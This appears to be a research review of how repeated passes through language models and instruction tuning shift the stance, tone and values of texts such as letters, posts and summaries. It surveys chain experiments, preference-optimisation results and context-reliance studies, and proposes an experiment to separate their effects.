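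One of the source texts is an angry comment that ends a friendship and calls the other person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the writer still ends the friendship and gives most of the same reasons, but in a formal, impersonal tone. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, the text recommends empathy and authentic relationships, and after 50 continuations it is a eulogy for a dear friend.

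The rephrased version suggests that a stance can survive a long chain even when the hostility does not. But the study did not measure stance or moral values, and all the models it used are much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

### Repeated paraphrase and translation

Some chains stop producing new sentences. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, took 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and BBC news, and had models rephrase them or translate them into another language and back, up to 50 times. When the software always picked the most probable next word, the chains usually began repeating earlier sentences within a few passes. From the same opening sentence, Qwen2.5-7B ended up alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", and Llama-3.1-8B between "The story commences with a prologue"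 and "The narrative begins with a prologue". When the software chose words with some randomness, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar two-step loops when models paraphrased text and when they polished, clarified, formalised or translated paragraphs. It attributes the loops to the tasks being easy to reverse, so a model asked to reword its own rewording tends to return to the earlier version. Qwen's loop includes the original sentence, so a chain can converge without losing anything.

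Repeated translation can do more damage. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes in wording, meaning and fact built up as models repeatedly translated English news into another language and back. Distortion depended on how similar the other language was to English and how common it was in the training data. This fits the earlier suggestion that unfamiliar languages cause errors, but doesn't show that the errors favoured any particular values.

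### Political arguments and moral emotions

The study closest to the subject of values is Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026). They ran each source text through 100 chains of 100 passes, telling Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of a message with the next AI agent.

| Measure | Source texts | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of ten texts about sweeteners, from 0 to 10 | 2.4 to 7.2 | About 4.4 |
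| Viewpoints present in a text about data privacy | 3 | 0.91 |
| Versions of that text that mention trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Versions of an angry post still classed as angry | 100% | 94% |
| Versions of a disgusted post still classed as disgusted | 100% | 4% |

The certainty result clearly shows an attractor, since hedged texts became firmer and assertive ones became milder. The lost viewpoints are harder to interpret because the instruction amounts to a request for a summary at every step. In a separate test, it cut a news story from 195 words to about 50. A viewpoint also counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so one that survived in a brief paraphrase could have been scored as missing.

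Disgust, which the researchers expressed through moral condemnation, mostly turned into hope (61%) or anxiety (33%). Shortening does not explain this well, because the angry and disgusted posts gave the same facts about a change of job. The result is the best evidence that a chain can remove a moral judgement while leaving other strong feelings intact. However, each emotion had only one source post, so something particular to that post might be responsible.

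Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote two political texts, one about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes and one about hosting a controversial speaker at a university. Each text gave two arguments for and two against. At the end of the chains, 19% of the key phrases from the arguments in favour remained, and 20% of those from the arguments against. The arguments chosen as more persuasive kept 25% of their key phrases and the weaker ones kept 14%, but this gap mostly disappeared when each argument went through a chain by itself.

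Both sides survived equally, which doesn't support the idea that repeated passes pull text toward one of them. But the study didn't establish which side is more common in the training data, and counting phrases can't show whether an argument changed sides.

Few real texts will pass through a model a hundred times, but much of the change came early. Disgust had already fallen to 16% by the tenth pass.

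### Where would stances end up?

Over repeated passes, the mix of stance labels can also settle toward a stable distribution. If every pass followed the rates in the invented transition table from earlier, the totals would change as follows.

| | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| After one pass | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| After two passes | 44% | 44% | 12% |
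| Eventually | 49% | 46% | 5% |

Any starting mix would end up with the same proportions, even one made up entirely of right texts. Individual texts would keep changing stance, but the changes would cancel out in the overall mix. With real data, this calculation would repeat the labelling errors as well as the model's changes, so it is safer to run the chain and label the texts at the end.

Liu and colleagues propose such chains as future work in *Stance Drift*. In their one-pass results, GPT-5.4 often turned mild opinions into strong ones, but it kept strong ones at least 98% of the time. These results suggest that if each pass handed on only a label, from which the model wrote a new argument, mild opinions would soon become strong and mostly stay that way. The certainty of the texts about sweeteners moved in the opposite direction.

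Where a text ends up can also depend on the topic. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 20 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written to express plain agreement with the proposition that people should abandon AI. Most of the readers judged that all 20 disagreed with it.

In another kind of chain, researchers train each model on text generated by the previous one, so the models change as well as the text. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) did this with political tweets and found that the share of neutral ones grew. It also found a lean to the left, slightly stronger in a chain of Falcon3-1B models and weaker in one of Llama-3.2-1B models.

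### Why the destination need not be the majority view

An attractor cannot be assumed to show the majority view in the training data. One theory seems to support such a link. If everyone in a chain updates like the ideal reasoner in the odds account, and picks answers in proportion to their probability, a long chain will reproduce their shared prior. But Perez and colleagues do not assume that models have priors in the way people do, and define an attractor only as the point where the numbers settle. Even if a chain did reveal a tuned model's prior, that prior would come partly from the tuning.

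The experiments give stronger reasons to doubt that training data alone explains how the text changes. GPT-3.5 had the same training data whether it was rephrasing the angry comment or continuing it, but one chain ended in a cool farewell and the other in a eulogy. In Ghafouri and Ferrara, anxiety remained after 100 passes in 96% of chains. One more pass, with an instruction to share the text with a human reader, cut this to 27%, and most of the anxious posts became hopeful, even though only the request had changed.

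Some end points fit several explanations equally well. Toxicity could end near zero because models are trained against insults or because most published writing is fairly polite. Moderate certainty could be the most common level in the training data, a tendency learned in tuning, or a compromise made more likely by the word "important".

A better test would use several issues on which the majority view in a model's training data is known, with the majority in favour on some and against on others. Researchers would start chains from matched letters on both sides of each issue, using the same request throughout. If the majority view causes the shift, the chains should end on the majority's side of each issue. If they end near neutral on every issue, or if a small change to the request changes where they end, the majority view is probably not the cause.

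## Does instruction tuning strengthen or weaken the drift?

Passing a text through a model repeatedly can show which way the text drifts, but not whether that direction comes from the base model's training data or from later tuning. Comparing base models with their tuned versions is the obvious way to find out.

Instruction tuning could plausibly weaken or strengthen the drift. A tuned model can follow requests such as "summarise this" and "keep the tone", while the original GPT-3 often wrote a comment or a reply instead of a summary. But tuning also teaches a style, and a model that has learned to give polite, balanced answers may make other people's letters polite and balanced too.

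Both things can happen at once, and an average can hide them. Suppose that a base model and its tuned version each summarise the park letter 100 times, and that the letter's position is −0.8. The base model writes 75 summaries at −0.8 and 25 stray comments that average 0. The tuned model writes 100 summaries at −0.6. Both models average −0.6, although the base model failed to summarise the letter a quarter of the time, while the tuned model softened the letter's position in every summary. It therefore helps to measure separately how often a model fails at the task, how much its outputs vary, and which way they drift.

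The evidence suggests that instruction tuning reduces failures. In the news experiment described earlier, a tuned version of GPT-3 was far more faithful than the base model. The other two questions are harder to answer.

### What tuning does to a model's own answers

Bhatia and colleagues followed four small base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. They tested saved copies of each model along the way, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics and five answers to each question. For a topic *T*, they averaged the probabilities of the three stances to get

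*v*(*T*) = (support, neutral, oppose),

so a model that always stayed neutral would score (0, 1, 0). The size of a change during training is the difference between two of these vectors, stance by stance. Its speed is the share of the training steps that a stance needs to get close to its highest or lowest point.

The sharpest contrast is in the smaller Llama model from the first section, which became much more neutral about immigration when trained on WildChat but moved toward supporting it by 0.15 when trained on Alpaca. The WildChat model got close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of training.

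In both cases the model came to resemble its tuning data. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. WildChat consists of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, which had itself been tuned and tended to reply neutrally, so the models tuned on WildChat may have learned neutrality from GPT-3.5. Neutrality therefore comes from particular tuning data, and tuning on other data may not produce it.

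Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference optimisation causes little or no further change, but their figures are less clear-cut. This table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed when they used three common methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO) with UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
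| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The biggest change is more than half the size of the WildChat effect on immigration (0.38), which is hard to call minimal. All nine figures are negative, so if preference optimisation affected these models' neutrality, it made them slightly less neutral.

The effect could be much larger with other data. In UltraFeedback and a second standard collection, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in things like length and tone. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's probability of support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.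 A company whose raters consistently preferred balanced answers could presumably teach balance in the same way, but the big companies don't publish their preference data.

These experiments all tested how models answer questions. In the formula from the first section, *y* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*, they show that tuning can move *m*, the position a model favours when it has no source text. They do not measure *w*, the weight the model gives to its own position when it has a source text. The two can be only weakly related. In the news-writing experiment described earlier, the models' preferences between political statements did not predict how they treated a minority view in a set of interviews.

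### Less variety

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) is an early direct comparison of a base model and a tuned one. In the study, 38 experienced writers wrote 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with suggestions from base GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT, its tuned successor. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

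To compare the content, the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo reduce each essay to a list of key points.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Key points that were unique | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Five-word phrases that were unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

(The middle row depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same. InstructGPT also came last with the three other cut-offs the researchers tried.)

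Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The parts people wrote themselves were no less varied, so the loss of variety came from the model's contributions. The loss was small, and the researchers did not label stances, so nobody knows whether the missing points were mostly on one side. Both models are also long out of date.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, had models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback answer each of 80 short prompts 100 times. The most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60% of a tuned model's answers to the same prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a passage roughly a sentence long. Base models repeated themselves much less, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling to make the overall variety of wording similar. The tuned models seemed to follow an outline, with fixed passages in a fixed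 order and freer text between them.

Repetition of this kind doesn't necessarily harm a source text. Summaries of the same letter should resemble each other, and ideally they all express the writer's view. The danger is that summaries of different letters will also resemble each other. Padmakumar and He's result is closer to that problem because it comes from comparing essays by different people.

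Li and colleagues also found, more importantly for continuing a text, that the tuned models were worse than their base versions at predicting what came next in human writing, including web pages, news stories and even conversations with chatbots. Further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. The tuned models' predictions were highly confident only when continuing their own words, where the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models.

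A tuned model given half of the park letter may therefore be worse at predicting how the writer would have finished it. Once the model has added a sentence or two, the rest may follow the model's usual outline. This would strengthen the effect in the odds account, where a model's own words count as evidence about what should come next. But Li and colleagues measured how well models predict words, and a continuation can differ from the writer's in every word and still express the same opinion.

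### Several views in one answer

Answers can also become more alike while each one covers more views. Suppose 100 people ask a model whether their town should fine rough sleepers. A base model might tell 60 yes and 40 no, while a tuned model might give all 100 the case for each side.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that instruction tuning mostly moves a model from distributional pluralism, where its answers taken together cover the range of views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer does. They put 434 disputed questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, five times each, and had GPT-4 label the answers "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no. The chat model answered "both" much more often, and its answers were about eleven times as long.

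They also checked whether the chat model had lost anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, the points that only the base model made tended to come from answers that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful. The base model's good answers usually contained little that the chat model had left out.

This is a fair reply to the worry about lost diversity in long answers. It also helps explain why Padmakumar and He found a loss, since an autocomplete suggestion is too short to set out several views. But GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and if it favors balanced answers, it may mark down a blunt, one-sided answer simply for not being balanced.

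The reply does not apply to editing or summarising. Someone who asks whether the fines are right may be glad to hear both sides, but someone who asks for a summary of the park letter wants only the letter's side, and adding the case for the fines weakens the letter. A habit of presenting both sides could therefore improve a model's advice but make its edits and summaries less faithful. Lake and colleagues can't say whether this happens, because they left rewriting and summarising tasks out of their set of open-ended questions.

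In their last experiment, they gave base models worked examples and hints about content. The resulting answers were about as similar to a tuned model's answers as the tuned model's answers were to each other. This makes it harder to blame tuning for the drift, since it suggests that tuning mostly selects a manner the base model already had. If so, the balanced tone comes from the base model's training data as well as from tuning, which made it the default.

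### Which values a tuned model defends

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how tuning might change the direction of drift. The researchers wrote 36 dilemmas that set one of Schwartz's ten values against another. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse. Most of the study concerns ten tuned models, but an appendix compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, with GPT-4o scoring the responses.

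Both versions expressed more of a value when the prompt assigned them a role that favoured it, such as an environmentalist in a dispute about a dam, than when they had no role, and less when the role was on the other side. In the tweet experiment described earlier, by contrast, the words "liberal" and "conservative" barely affected most base models. The dilemmas described the role in much more detail, which may explain the difference.

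The base and tuned models differed more when a prompt mentioned critics of a value and asked about its downsides. GPT-4o scored each response from −2 (a strong attack on the value) to +2 (a strong defence). The tuned model criticised power more strongly than the base model did (−1.35 versus −0.67). It also defended universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature, more strongly (+0.58 versus +0.15), even though the prompt asked for its downsides.

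If this habit extends to other people's writing, a tuned model would soften some letters more than others. It might tone down an attack on equal treatment but keep or even sharpen an attack on people who seek power. A researcher who tested only one of those letters would get a misleading idea of the drift.

The largest differences appeared when a prompt required an immediate choice between two values. The table shows how far each value rose or fell in priority compared with the ordinary version of the dilemma.

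| Value | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The prompt may explain much of the base model's sharp shift toward power. It is headed "Commander's urgent update" and describes the reader as "the sole authority with the power to act". A base model continues whatever document it receives, and this one would probably continue in a commander's voice. On this reading, the base model was faithful to its prompt, and tuning made it less faithful.

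Zhang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. It covers only one pair of models and uses dilemmas rather than personal writing such as letters. Still, it suggests that instruction tuning can change which values a model favors without removing its ability to take a side.

### Does a tuned model rely less on the text?

The experiments so far mostly concern *m*. Other researchers have studied something closer to *w* by giving models a text that contradicts what they learned in training.

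*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models of about 7 billion parameters at many points during supervised fine-tuning. Some test questions came with altered biographies of real people or passages about invented world events. Others asked the model to change the ending of a famous saying, such as by completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". A model that relied on memory instead of the prompt would write "fonder".

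During instruction tuning, the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that followed the prompt rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. The same pattern appeared with the other two models and with three sets of tuning data, while scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. Telling the model to put the supplied text ahead of its own knowledge didn't prevent the fall.

Tuning at first made Llama 2 follow the prompt much more often, but most of that gain was lost as tuning continued. The tuned model still followed the prompt slightly more often than the base model, so these figures don't prove that tuning makes models ignore their context, although people sometimes cite the decline as proof.

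#### Why reliance rises and then falls

Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to mixing two kinds of training examples. In some, the model needs the supplied text to answer correctly, as when a user pastes in a table of scores and asks for a ranking. In others, the text repeats what the model has already learned, as when a user pastes in an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for.

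At the start of tuning, the model makes its biggest errors on examples like the table of scores. Training adjusts a model most where its errors are largest, so the model learns to use the supplied text. Once those errors shrink, more of the remaining error comes from examples like the one about Messi. The model can reduce that error by relying on memory, and it uses the text less.

The researchers prove a version of this for a very simple model with a single layer. Let *p*ₜ be the probability of the answer in the text and *p*ₘ the probability of the remembered one, and let

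*M* = *p*ₜ / (*p*ₜ + *p*ₘ).

Under the proof's assumptions, *M* rises in the first training step and falls in the second. The proof does not establish whether *M* ends above or below its starting point.

Experiments on a real model fit the explanation. Removing training examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not stop the fall in the model's reliance on the text for questions about capitals, so the model was not just memorising new facts. Keeping only the examples that came with a text did not help either. But when the researchers removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the text, reliance barely fell.

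#### Attention to the user's words

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related problem in models that companies had already released. They asked the base and tuned versions of eight open models to find a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text, and most of the tuned versions did worse than their base versions.

The cause seemed to be the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Without the template, the tuned models recovered, and some did better than their base versions. With it, they gave less attention to the user's words and more to the assistant's. Attention here means the weights that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. The drop in performance was often small. Llama 2 13B, for example, found 92% of the key words with the template and 96% without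 it.

When someone asks a model to edit a letter, the whole letter falls between the markers around the user's message. A model that gives less weight to the words between those markers might lose more of the writer's view, although finding a hidden sentence is a very different task from preserving an opinion.

Wang and colleagues propose adding a marker to training examples in which the answer depends heavily on the user's text. Only 10 to 23% of the requests in three popular datasets met this condition. After training, users can add the marker to a request when they want the model to rely on the text they supply. In the best case, the marker raised Llama 2 7B's score on the hidden-sentence test from 34% to 70%. That model's rating for following general instructions fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, but ratings rose in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

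#### The choice of tuning data

In both accounts, the cause is the examples used for tuning rather than tuning itself, and a later experiment supports this. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tuned two versions of each of three base models, one with relevant passages in the training examples and one without. On questions whose passage contradicted common knowledge, average accuracy was 73% for the models trained with passages and 58% for the others. In one of the models, the passage received the most attention for 61% of generated words after training with passages and 24% after training without them. The models trained with passages did worse than the others when they had to answer from memory.

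Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the nearest evidence on summaries in *Dancing in Chains*. They first trained LLaMA-7B to summarise articles and answer questions from passages, then trained it on general instructions that came without any source text. Its score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Longer outputs explain only part of the fall, since short ones also became less faithful. Because the model had already been trained to be faithful, the experiment shows that general tuning can weaken that skill, but not that a tuned model is less faithful than a base one.

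These are all small models, and most are old. Newer models of similar size still have the weakness. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 56% when the supplied text conflicted with what it had learned in training. None of the experiments tested models close to the best available in December 2026.

#### From facts to opinions

It is uncertain how far this applies to values. A model has usually seen one correct capital for a country but many opinions about fining rough sleepers, so its memory should bias its output less toward any one view. Summarising and editing also depend more obviously on the source text than answering a quiz question does.

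The mechanism could still carry over. If most of the letters in the tuning data express familiar views, a model can often guess what a summary should contain without reading the letter closely. It would then do worst on letters with unusual views, as the majority-prior hypothesis predicts. To remedy this, the tuning data would need to include faithful summaries and edits of texts whose views the model would not have guessed.

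Training on unusual opinions about parks might do little for unusual opinions on other subjects, such as religion. When Goyal and colleagues added training examples with altered facts, models improved on similar biography questions but not on famous sayings. In one case, accuracy on ordinary reading questions also fell from 76% to 62%.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these studies compared how a base model and its tuned version summarize or edit the same letters from both sides of an issue. This comparison could be run on Llama 2 and OLMo, two model families that Li and colleagues used, because the developers of both have released base and tuned versions.

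The main difficulty is getting the base model to do the task. Putting worked examples in the prompt largely solved this for base GPT-3 on news articles. With letters, the examples would need to include equal numbers for and against, since a base model might imitate their opinions as well as their format. The tuned model should receive the same prompts, both with and without its chat template.

Researchers could first count the outputs that are not summaries, which measures task failure. For the rest, they could plot each output's position against its letter's position and fit a straight line. By the formula, the slope is 1 − *w* and the intercept is *wm*, so the line gives both the prior's weight, *w*, and its position, *m*. Here are two invented models.

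| | Letter at −0.8 | Letter at +0.8 | *w* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.56 | +0.72 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Tuned model | −0.56 | +0.56 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both models soften the letter against the fines by the same amount, so testing only that letter would suggest that tuning made no difference. The letter in favour shows that tuning moved the prior to neutral and increased its weight.

Running each letter several times would show how much the outputs vary. As with the chains in the previous section, the test should cover issues with different majority views. Otherwise, a shift toward the majority view could be mistaken for a shift toward politeness.

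Testing only the final tuned model could miss much of how tuning affects drift. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, reliance on the prompt often peaked before the model had seen all of its tuning data once, so copies saved during training might preserve an author's view better than the final model. Only the developers of the strongest models can check this in those models, because they don't release the base versions.
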